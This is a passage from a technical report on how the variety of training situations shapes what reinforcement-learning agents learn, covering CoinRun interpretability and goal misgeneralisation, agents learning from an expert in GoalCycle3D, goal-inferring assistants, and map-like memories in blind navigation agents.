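Lindner and colleagues also note that a messy room may only mean that its owner is too busy to clean it. Real homes are ambiguous in other ways too. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange household objects in virtual kitchens, bathrooms and other settings, then tested whether a program could put further objects where each person would. The best program used the language model GPT-4 and chose the right place 59% of the time. Programs without a language model reached at most 37% in familiar settings. People were less consistent than the hand-written rules used in some earlier datasets, and often accepted several places for the same object.

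## CoinRun and a simulated room: how variety in training changes the concepts learned

The apple experiments changed what the agent's reward depended on. An experimenter can also keep the reward fixed and change how much the training situations differ from one another. CoinRun, a simple video game, suits this kind of experiment because a program can generate as many levels as the experimenter wants.

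### What a CoinRun agent detects

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun as a game in which the character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some moving, and touching one kills the character. The coin provides the only reward. The layout changes from level to level, but the kinds of object and the rules stay the same.

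In 2020, a team at OpenAI published a study of a network that plays CoinRun. Its input is a 64 by 64 pixel image. The network has no memory, so the game shows the character's speed in a corner of the image. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which estimates the chance that the character will reach the coin, with later success counting slightly less. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

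The team wanted to know which parts of the hidden activity raised or lowered the value. Suppose the value were simply

V = 0.5 + 0.1c − 0.2s

where c is the activity of a coin detector and s is the activity of a buzzsaw detector. If c is 2 and s is 1, the coin detector adds 0.2 and the buzzsaw detector subtracts 0.2. In a real network, the effect of one detector depends on how active it and all the others are. The team therefore measured the value's sensitivity to each activity aᵢ at ten points on the way from zero activity to the actual activity, and used the average:

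contribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × average of ∂V/∂aᵢ

They used these contributions to combine a layer's channels into a few features, then looked at the game images in which each feature was most active. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, different features responded to coins, to buzzsaws, to enemies moving left, and to enemies or the character moving right.

To test whether the agent used these features, the team edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one of them. This is the method of removing a direction from the activity, made permanent. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

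| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected its intended obstacle, so the agent was using both features. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent hit buzzsaws much less often, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

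### The diversity hypothesis

The OpenAI team could interpret many features in the third layer but few in the others. The third layer locates objects, and CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level. The game has only a handful of low-level visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to contain memorised colour combinations. At a higher level of abstraction, the game follows a few simple rules, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

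This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network usually develops interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction if its training situations vary enough at that level, and only if they do. A feature is interpretable if people can tell what it responds to.

The team based the "only if" part on the idea that a feature has to be fairly general before people can interpret it. If the training situations are all alike, the network can memorise them and gains nothing from general features. The "if" part is looser. The team did not expect diversity to be enough in every case, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. They expected it to be enough very often, because they thought a lack of diversity is usually what prevents a network from generalising.

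So the hypothesis involves two of the environment statistics from the start of this report, variability and task relevance, and predicts that variability is usually the one that is lacking.

### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number, and tested every agent on new levels. Two researchers then judged eight features of each agent by whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. For example, it did not make sense for a background object to affect the value.

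| Training levels | Success on new levels, average | Features judged interpretable, average | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All of the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so their training scores did not reveal these differences. The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised them. Their value estimates rose smoothly over the course of a level, as though based on the number of steps remaining, and the features behind those estimates focused on irrelevant background objects.

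Coins, buzzsaws and enemies should be about as common in 100 random levels as in 100,000, and the reward was identical, so neither frequency nor reward can explain why the features changed. They probably changed because a network can use the scenery to memorise what to do in each of 100 levels, but can't do this for 100,000 and has to detect the obstacles instead.

As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, success on new levels rose by about 11 percentage points, but the share of interpretable features stayed low. Most of the rise in interpretability came between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels.

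The team called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judgements were subjective, and the two researchers disagreed widely about the agents trained on 100 levels. They weren't told how many levels an agent had trained on, but could partly guess from how smoothly its value rose. They also stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it.

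Interpretability is also a different measure from a probe's score. If a network spread information about coins over many channels, no single feature might look like a coin detector, but a probe might still read the coin's position from all the channels together. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agents trained on 100 levels lacked this information.

### Variety that the task doesn't need

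The hypothesis predicts that more varied graphics should make the early layers easier to interpret. The team tested this by generating new appearances for the game's objects and adding several kinds of noise to the images. They then used a standard method that searches for the image that most strongly activates a chosen neuron. This method often produces recognisable patterns for networks that classify photographs, but for CoinRun it produced featureless clouds of colour, and the added variety made no noticeable difference.

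The team thought this was because CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. Even with the new graphics, an agent can play well by picking out small arrangements of pixels. They suggested that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. This fits the results with rewards in earlier sections, but the test was indirect because the method might have failed on meaningful features.

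Robotics researchers often use domain randomisation, which means varying a simulation at random, for example in its colours and lighting, so that a robot trained in it can cope with the real world. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) tested whether this makes a network's representations more redundant, by switching off individual units and measuring how much performance varied. The results did not support the idea, and the agents trained with randomisation simply performed better when the images were noisy.

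### The agent that ran past the coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin always lies at the right-hand end, beside a wall, so an agent may learn to run there rather than look for coins, despite what the coin feature suggests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and tested them on levels where the coin lay somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

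The agents did pick up many of the moved coins, but probably by accident. In a replication by *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication that used a different training algorithm and a network with memory. When the experimenters made the coin invisible, that agent earned almost the same reward as before.

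The OpenAI team's published agent, the one with the coin feature, behaved the same way. The researchers who discovered the problem ran the agent on levels where the coin had been moved, and it ignored every coin it didn't happen to run into.

Redundancy explains how an agent can detect coins and still run past them. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network can produce this rise from the coin, the wall or both:

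rise = c × (coin in view) + w × (wall in view), with c + w = 2

In training, the coin and the wall always appear together, so any c and w that add up to 2 earn the same reward. The network might use c = 1 and w = 1, or c = 0 and w = 2. These networks give different answers only when the coin appears without the wall. The agent in the OpenAI study also seems to have relied partly on context. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% because of a yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall.

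Langosco and colleagues measured the value their network assigned to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level. The coin made no discernible difference, so c in the equation was close to zero.

The agent's policy and value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, although both were trained on the same levels. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually lies. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

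Learning to detect the coin and learning to pursue it therefore depend on different kinds of variation in the training levels. Features for objects appeared when the layout of the levels varied. To learn to pursue the coin, an agent needs levels where the coin's position varies relative to everything else that predicts the reward, and 100,000 ordinary levels don't provide this. Good detection may need this variation too. When the researchers repeated the OpenAI team's feature analysis on levels with moved coins, several features responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to pick out coins regardless of their surroundings, though the researchers considered this result inconclusive.

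### How often the coin has to move

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of the levels. When that share was just 2%, the agents ran past the coin far less often. Larger shares reduced this behavior further.

It is surprising that moving only 2% of the coins was enough, because so little reward was at stake. If an agent that always runs right gets a moved coin 59% of the time, it misses the other 41%, so moving 2% of the coins reduces its total reward by only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%. Training was evidently sensitive enough to this small loss to correct the agent's behavior.

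The range of coin positions matters as well as the share of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level later collected coins anywhere in a level. But variety over a small area is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, at first always placing it in the upper right corner. When the researchers placed it at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

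Training can also confound features other than position, such as colour and shape. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When Langosco and colleagues then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Training had never separated colour from shape, so the preference for colour came from the network and its training algorithm. The 108 maze agents described near the start of this report generally relied more on shape, so agents do not always favour colour.

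*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which training can fail to rule out a substitute goal because too few levels penalize it. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the substitute goal loses reward, and scale the reward to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training stops as soon as the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that always pursues the substitute can meet this criterion, because it loses at most α on average. Training can therefore produce such an agent, though the theorem does not show that it will.

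Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs right has no regret in an ordinary level but maximum regret in a level where it runs past the coin. If a second program keeps selecting the levels with the highest regret, levels with moved coins become common in training until the agent goes to the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent which nearly minimises its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise in this way to any level the program could have chosen. In their gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than sampling levels at random, but they sometimes failed too.

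The method works only if the program can create the informative situations and the reward is correct in them. Both requirements are easy to meet in a game but much harder with people. If a designer wants an agent to respect people's wishes, the informative situations are the ones where people want something unusual, which is where a simple reward is most likely to be wrong.

An agent might also learn from varied situations without receiving information about reward in them. *CoinRun* describes an algorithm that kept learning this way on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent with this algorithm went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Perhaps a learner only needs to find out that the coin isn't always at the end of the level, provided that it then continues to treat getting the coin and reaching the end as two possible goals.

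### Words and viewpoints in a simulated room

CoinRun varies the layout and has a single goal. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues varied objects and instructions in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019). Their agent moved around a simulated room in the first person, read short instructions such as "find a toothbrush", and earned a reward for following them. They tested it on word combinations it had not seen in training.

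Some combinations were easy for the agent. After learning to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them, it lifted the others almost perfectly when asked.

Negation was harder. The room contained two objects, and an instruction such as "find [something that is] not a box" meant that the agent should go to the other one. The agent practised finding all of the objects by name, but practised negation with only some of the names. The experimenters then tested negation with the rest, where guessing gives 0.50:

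| Objects used to practise negation | Accuracy on those objects | Accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With six objects, the agent followed its training instructions perfectly but did worse than chance on the new ones. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five practice objects. This works in training but fails for a new word, because neither object in the room is then a practice object. With 100 objects, the agent would have to memorise a separate list of 99 for each word, so a general rule becomes easier to learn. The CoinRun agents may have stopped memorising levels for the same reason.

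A second set of tests varied the agent's view. The agent learned to visit ten objects by name and to carry three of them to a bed. The experimenters then asked it to carry the other seven. They ran the same task in a flat grid seen from above and in the three-dimensional room, with five agents in each condition:

| Environment | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
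| Grid, fixed view | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Three-dimensional room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the grid and the room. It also hid part of the grid, and having to remember what was out of sight might have improved the agent's representations. To check this, the researchers enlarged the centred view until it always showed the whole room. Accuracy was 0.64, so hidden information was not the cause.

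Hill and colleagues think the centred view helps because the agent always appears in the same place. An object one step to its left then looks much the same wherever the agent is standing, whereas in the fixed view this relationship looks different in every square. The improvement thus came from removing variation that was irrelevant to the task, so more variety is not always better.

The number of practice objects probably mattered here too. In an earlier version of the task in the three-dimensional room, the agent practised putting nearly 20 objects on a bed or a tray, and then put new objects in the right place more than 90% of the time. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

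Seeing objects from many angles may also help. Hill and colleagues trained one network to pick out an object of a given colour and shape from a still image, and another to walk up to it. On new combinations of colour and shape, the network trained on still images was right 80% of the time and the one trained to walk was right 100% of the time. An agent that walks towards an object sees it from many angles, as the chicks did when their object turned. But the two networks also had different training objectives, and the still images showed the objects from further away, so the extra views may not fully explain the difference.

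These experiments measured the agents' behavior but did not examine the activity inside their networks. An agent that follows new negated instructions must have something that works like negation, at least for the objects in the test. The experiments don't show whether its network contains a separate feature for "not" that a researcher could read or remove.

### Later tests of variety

In its main experiment, the OpenAI team trained agents on different numbers of levels and compared their features. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated this experiment, but several newer studies are relevant to parts of it.

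*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) examines whether an agent's network represents situations with similar meanings in similar ways. The agents played CoinRun and three similar games from Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels. Generated levels make a better test than the fixed scenes used in earlier studies, where situations with similar meanings also look alike. The researchers found clusters of situations that they could describe in words, and 15 people who watched clips from them mostly agreed that the clusters made sense.

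This fits the diversity hypothesis but hardly tests it, because all the agents trained on varied levels. Zhang and colleagues also added a clustering module to the network and trained it together with the agent, which made the clusters denser. When they plotted the features of an ordinary agent with a standard method, they saw no clear clusters. The module may therefore have created some of the structure they found.

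Other studies separate kinds of variety but measure only behaviour. In the puzzle games of *Witness* (2026), what a model learned on a fixed set of layouts carried over to new layouts with the same rules, so the researchers decided to vary the rules instead. The model could already solve some levels before its reinforcement learning began, so it probably had useful features from earlier training and less need to memorise. This may explain the difference from CoinRun, where 100 layouts were far too few. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that common measures of diversity capture mostly surface differences, such as a task's wording, rather than differences in how an environment works.

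Variety in tasks doesn't always help much. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), small networks learned to calculate between 1 and 16 properties of permutations, which are reorderings of a list. With more properties in training, their accuracy on properties they hadn't trained on rose from 12% to 17%, still below the 33% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer for each property.

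The strongest challenge to the idea that the environment alone determines which features an agent learns comes from Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They trained two agents in the same maze, with the same images and almost the same network. One, a DQN like Wichers's agent, learned how much reward to expect from each action. The other used PPO, like the OpenAI team's CoinRun agent, and adjusted the probabilities of its actions directly. Both learned to solve the maze.

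Two places in a maze can be similar in at least two ways. They can be equivalent in the structure of the task, or they can share a best action. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right squares are structurally equivalent because both are one step from the goal, although the best move is right from the first and up from the second. The bottom left square is two steps away, but it shares a best action with the bottom right square because "up" is a good move from both.

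The DQN represented structurally equivalent places similarly, while the PPO agent did so for places that shared a best action. Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, which collects data as PPO does but learns expected rewards as a DQN does, to test whether this difference came from the learning objective or from how each algorithm collects its data. The third agent's representations resembled the DQN's. In tests on several Atari games, algorithms whose representations reflected the structure of the environment also transferred better to new tasks.

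Enough variety in an environment may therefore give an agent reason to learn a concept without determining which one it learns. In the apple world, a DQN has to represent how much it stands to lose, which a person's anger directly affects. A PPO agent could instead group an angry person with anything else that requires pressing the same button. Nobody has trained and probed a PPO agent there, so it is unclear whether the score of 0.93 would hold for PPO.

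## Agents that learn by watching an expert

A CoinRun agent can see almost everything it needs on the screen. When an agent lacks information it needs, it can benefit from watching another agent that knows more. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, tests whether reinforcement learning can teach an agent to learn this way. The team published a revised version in *Nature Communications* as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

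The game GoalCycle3D is set in a simulated three-dimensional world with at least four coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in a particular cyclic order, in either direction. It earns 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one, except that the first sphere it enters always earns a point. The order changes from episode to episode, and nothing in the scene reveals it. A random order is correct one time in three with four spheres and one time in twelve with five.

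A second player, the expert, is a simple program that is given the order of the spheres and visits them in turn. The agent senses its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner, and its neural network has memory. The agent gets no reward when the expert succeeds.

### Why hidden information makes an expert useful

The team argues that reinforcement learning can't teach an agent to learn from an expert in a "fully observed tabular" setting where the expert's behaviour doesn't affect the reward. In a fully observed setting, the agent sees everything that determines its reward, which here would include the order of the spheres. In a tabular setting, it stores a separate value for every action in every state, so what it learns in one state doesn't carry over to others.

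The argument compares two states that differ only in what the expert is doing. The agent's reward depends on the order of the spheres and on its own movements, and both states already contain this information. Each action therefore has the same expected reward in both states, so the agent has no reason to treat them differently.

Hiding the order changes this. Four spheres, A, B, C and D, have three possible cycles if we ignore direction: ABCD, ABDC and ACBD. Suppose the agent has entered A and then B and earned a point for each, which rules out ACBD. Going to C next would earn 1 point if the cycle is ABCD and lose 1 point if it is ABDC, so the expected reward is 0. But if the agent has seen the expert go from A to B to C, the cycle must be ABCD, and going to C is worth 1 point. The expert gives the agent information about the rewards without changing them. The agent also needs memory, because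 the expert's earlier path is no longer in view.

GoalCycle3D also differs from the tabular setting in that the agent's network treats similar situations alike. An expert could therefore help even an agent that had all the information but couldn't easily work out what to do with it. The experiment doesn't separate this reason for watching the expert from the need for missing information.

An earlier gridworld study by Borsa and colleagues gives some evidence that hidden information matters. Agents that trained beside an expert did better than solitary agents only when the expert used information hidden from them, according to *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020).

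### Measuring what the agent learns from the expert

The DeepMind team measured cultural transmission, by which they mean how much the agent's score improves while the expert is present and after it leaves:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score in an episode. A_full is the agent's score when the expert is present throughout, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score without the expert. If the expert scores 20, three simple kinds of agent would get these results:

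| Agent | Expert present throughout | Expert leaves halfway | No expert | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only follows the expert | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows, then remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that never scores a point also has a CT of 0, so CT is meaningful only alongside the agent's score. Intermediate values can be ambiguous too. An agent that scores 15, 15 and 0 in the three conditions also has a CT of 0.75, although it follows the expert imperfectly and remembers everything it learned by doing so.

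### From following to independence

The team first trained an agent on games with four spheres in a small, flat world without obstacles. Its training went through four phases:

1. **Exploring.** The agent learned to move around but its score barely improved.
2. **Following.** It learned to follow the expert from sphere to sphere, and CT rose to 0.75.
3. **Remembering.** It learned to continue along the route after the expert disappeared, and CT approached 1.
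4. **Becoming independent.** CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising.

In the last phase, the agent worked out the order by trying spheres and seeing which ones earned points. It then completed the cycle more efficiently than the expert, which always walked through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge was enough. Agents that had not first learned from an expert did not develop this strategy.

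The agent relied less and less on the expert once it could solve the task alone. But CT measures only behaviour, so the drop in CT doesn't show that the network stopped representing the expert.

To keep the expert useful, the team made the tasks harder as the agent improved. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, widens the range of training tasks when CT is above one threshold and narrows it when CT is below another. When they used it to enlarge the world gradually, CT stayed above 0.7 and the agent did not become independent of the expert.

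The researchers varied seven properties when training their best agent, including the number of obstacles, the expert's speed and how often the expert disappeared. The agent trained for more than 300 hours, at about 4 million steps per hour. They then tested it with recordings of a human player as the expert, in place of the program. In empty worlds with four spheres, its CT reached 0.85, though all the recordings came from one member of the team.

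Changing the routes prevented the agent from memorising them, as adding levels did in the CoinRun experiment on the diversity hypothesis. Increasing the difficulty also kept the expert's knowledge useful, a role that variety did not have in CoinRun.

### What happened when the team removed each ingredient

During training, the network also had to predict the expert's position relative to the agent from its memory, in addition to maximizing reward. The team called this auxiliary objective the attention loss. Training used the true position only as the target for this prediction, so the agent didn't need it afterward.

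The team removed one ingredient at a time and trained each version ten times:

| What they removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent avoided the spheres and earned nothing |
| Memory | It earned nothing |
| The attention loss | It ignored the expert and earned nothing |
| The expert's absences during training | It learned faster but couldn't continue without the expert |
| Adaptive difficulty, with hard tasks from the start | It hardly learned |
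| Adaptive difficulty, with random tasks throughout | Its CT was about half that of the full agent |

The version without the attention loss is the most informative for this report's question. Its environment contained the same kind of expert, and following the expert would have earned points. The agent didn't learn to use the expert, even though the expert was common and relevant to the task.

Ndousse and colleagues explain how this can happen. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust an agent's policy roughly in proportion to

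Σ ∇ log π(a|s) R

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the change to the network that would make action a more likely in state s, and R is the reward that follows. Suppose an agent sees an expert unlock a door but never reaches a reward itself in that episode. R is then zero at every step, so the agent learns nothing from what it saw. Watching the expert would be useful if the agent already knew how to copy it, but the agent has to earn some reward by copying before the reward can teach it to watch.

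An auxiliary objective avoids this problem because it trains the network even without reward. Ndousse and colleagues tested this in an earlier, two-dimensional version of the game, with three tiles to visit and a penalty of 1.5 points for a wrong one. After the first tile, a random choice is right half the time and loses 0.25 points on average. Two skilled agents were present, and each agent's colour showed how well it was doing.

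Agents trained only to earn reward failed in every run. They stopped after the first tile, with a total of 1 point, even though experts were in the same world. Other agents also had to predict the next image, and most of these eventually outscored the experts. They waited while the experts made the mistakes that lost points, then followed them. Agents trained alone with the same prediction objective did not solve the task, so the objective helped by enabling agents to make use of the experts.

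This objective is less specific than the attention loss, because it doesn't indicate which part of the image is another agent. But to predict the next image well, the network has to predict where the other agents will move. Reconstructing the current image also helped, but less. The autoencoder in the apple world also reconstructed images, but it wasn't trained on reward.

When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, the agents learned the order by trial and error instead of relying on the experts. With the penalty, reliance could grow over time. One agent first learned to explore by itself, but after about 500,000 episodes it depended on the experts and did worse without them. When the researchers removed the experts from 75% of the later episodes, the agent kept its ability both to explore alone and to learn from experts. Whether an agent continues to rely on an expert therefore seems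 to depend on how much reward it loses by finding things out alone.

Auxiliary objectives don't always help. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) tested one based on the work of Ndousse and colleagues, and in almost all cases it made the agents perform worse. All the agents in that comparison were beginners, so perhaps they had nothing useful to learn from watching one another.

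### A unit that signals the expert's presence

Bhoopchand and colleagues also looked for information about the expert inside the agent's network. They recorded the 512 units of its memory over 200 episodes and trained a probe to predict from these recordings whether the expert was present. A small group of units received more than 90% of the weight the probe assigned, and the team called these "social neurons". In an example published by DeepMind (2022), one unit's activity stayed around 0 while the expert was present and rose to about 0.15 after the expert left.

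The team then replaced the social neurons' activity with random values, and separately replaced the activity of all the other units. The social neurons alone were enough to predict the expert's presence reliably.

The team measured how these interventions affected the probe's accuracy, not the agent's behaviour, so the results show where the probe found its information but not that the agent used it. A stronger test would change the social neurons while the agent is playing and check whether it stops following the expert and starts relying on memory.

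There is better evidence that the agent used what the expert showed it. Every game has two equally good solutions, one for each direction around the cycle. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. But we can't tell from this which units carried the information.

The team concludes that the attention loss was at least partly responsible for the social neurons. This loss trained the agent's memory to represent the expert's position, and it had ten times the weight of the reinforcement learning objective. In the agent trained without it, the probe's accuracy was low and no unit qualified as a social neuron.

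It is hard to tell how much the reward contributed, because the agent without the attention loss also never learned to earn points from the expert. One could train another agent with the attention loss beside a player that wanders at random, just as Wichers trained an agent without the penalty for the simulated human's anger. If the same units appeared, the expert's usefulness probably did not cause them.

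Another unit, which the team called the "goal neuron", is active from when the agent itself enters a sphere until it leaves. It responds this way whether or not the expert is present, and even when the agent re-enters a sphere that no longer gives a reward. Despite its name, the unit therefore does not indicate the expert's goal.

### What the agent doesn't need to know about the expert

The agent can follow an expert without representing what the expert knows or wants. In a test where the expert walked an incorrect route, the agent followed it and repeated the same mistakes after the expert left. The expert had always known the correct order in training, so the agent had no reason to distinguish knowledgeable experts from ignorant ones.

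Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a wider range of experts, including some that make mistakes and some with different objectives. An agent might then learn whom to follow. They also point out that the agent may remember a path through the world instead of the order of the spheres. Moving the spheres when the expert disappears would show which one it remembers. They leave open whether this kind of training could lead an agent to represent another's beliefs, desires or intentions.

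### Assistants that have to infer a goal

An agent has more reason to represent someone's goal if its reward depends on helping them achieve it. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents to collect objects in a five-by-five grid. Only one agent, the principal, knew which of two kinds of object to collect. The other, the assistant, had to infer this from the principal's behaviour. Both gained 1 point for each correct object that either collected and lost 1 point for each wrong one.

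In one version, the agents also lost 0.4 points whenever the principal moved, so the principal had a reason to leave most of the work to the assistant. The average joint scores on new layouts were:

| Assistant | Principal moves freely | Principal's moves are penalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Told which kind to collect | 4.9 | 4.0 |

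The assistant with memory performed nearly as well as the one that already knew the goal. With the penalty, it earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points itself. It learned from the principal's movements and sometimes also from the principal staying still.

When Woodward and colleagues limited each agent's view to the neighbouring squares, the assistant stayed near the principal until the principal's behaviour revealed the goal, then went off to collect objects. In another test, the assistant was told the goal in only half of the tasks. The agents had no separate channel for communication, but they developed something like a question and an answer. When the assistant didn't know the goal, it moved to where the principal could see it, and the principal stepped towards the object only if the pair should collect it.

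The assistants could also work with people. Ten participants played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone, scoring an average of 4.2 with it and 3.8 without it. The assistant chose the wrong kind of object in 12% of games. In the rest, the average was 4.7, about the same as when the assistant played with its original partner. So its main difficulty was inferring what a person wanted, because it had learned to do this from the habits of one artificial partner.

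This game had only two possible goals, so one bit of information was enough to identify the right one. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a much harder task, in which an assistant helps to build a house in an environment based on Minecraft, but only the human player knows what the finished house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so identifying one would take over 1,300 bits if all were equally likely. But houses have regular structures, so a few of the player's actions can reveal a good deal about the rest of the house.

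The assistant and the player share a reward of 1 point for each correct change to the building and lose 1 point for each wrong one. Laidlaw and colleagues trained several assistants with a simulated human and tested them on new houses:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built |
|---|---|
| PPO with memory | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% |
| The same, with adjusted rewards | 3.5% |
| The same, with an auxiliary objective as well | 7.2% |
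| AssistanceZero | 27.0% |

Here too, reward depended on a hidden fact about someone else, but reward alone taught the agent little. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because an untrained assistant usually puts blocks in the wrong places. It learns to avoid these losses by building almost nothing, so it has little chance to discover that it could help by inferring the player's goal.

AssistanceZero's network has additional outputs that predict the human's actions and the reward, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With this assistant, the simulated human needed 158 building actions on average instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. In an example with a real player, the assistant built the walls too high. The player removed one block, and the assistant then removed the others at that height.

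This suggests that the assistant used the correction to revise its estimate of the goal. But training directly encouraged the network to represent the goal, because predicting the reward amounts to predicting which blocks the player wants.

Woodward's assistants had no such prediction objective, so they offer a better test of whether reward alone leads agents to represent goals. Their behaviour depended on the principal's goal, but a simple rule such as "collect whatever the principal collects first" could explain much of it. Probes have decoded a partner's destination from agents in the landmark game of Matiisen and colleagues, and a partner's abilities from agents in the Overcooked experiment of Mon-Williams and colleagues. A similar probe could test whether an assistant's memory encodes which kind of object the principal wants before the principal has collected anything. The results should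 be compared with those from an assistant that watches the same principals but earns a point for either kind of object, so that its reward doesn't depend on which kind they want.

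## Maps and world models in trained agents, and proofs that some are unavoidable

An agent that can't get hidden information by following an expert has to infer it from its past observations and actions, and it may also have to predict what its actions will lead to. Several experiments have found maps, positions and plans inside agents trained on ordinary tasks. There is also a proof that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world responds to its actions.

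### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to find their way around virtual copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. At the start of an episode, the agent receives the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It can move forward by 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. After each step it receives only its position and heading relative to where it started. Its network has a memory but no component designed to hold a map.

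The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal, measured along the shortest walkable route, and for stopping at the goal. It could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position had changed less than it should have.

In houses that were new to them, the agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes. Their routes had an efficiency of 62.9%, on a scale where 100% means taking the shortest route every time and a failed episode counts as zero. A hand-written program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even though it received the better direction, left or right, at each wall.

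A linear probe on the agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, where guessing gives 50%. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy.

The agent also used information from much further back. When its memory held only the current observation, it almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This shows that the agent relies on information from its past, but not that it stores this information as a map.

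The team copied the memory of an agent that had just reached its goal into a second agent, then sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. Its routes had an efficiency of 85%. The second agent skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes cut through areas the first had never entered. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start, so the memory held more than a list of moves.

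Only part of the improvement came from the memory. A second agent that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network led along the same path, scored about 13 points lower than one with the transplant. The second agent had also trained with transplanted memories, so it worked rather like a probe trained to extract information from them. Its success shows that the memory contained usable information about the house, but not that the first agent used all of it.

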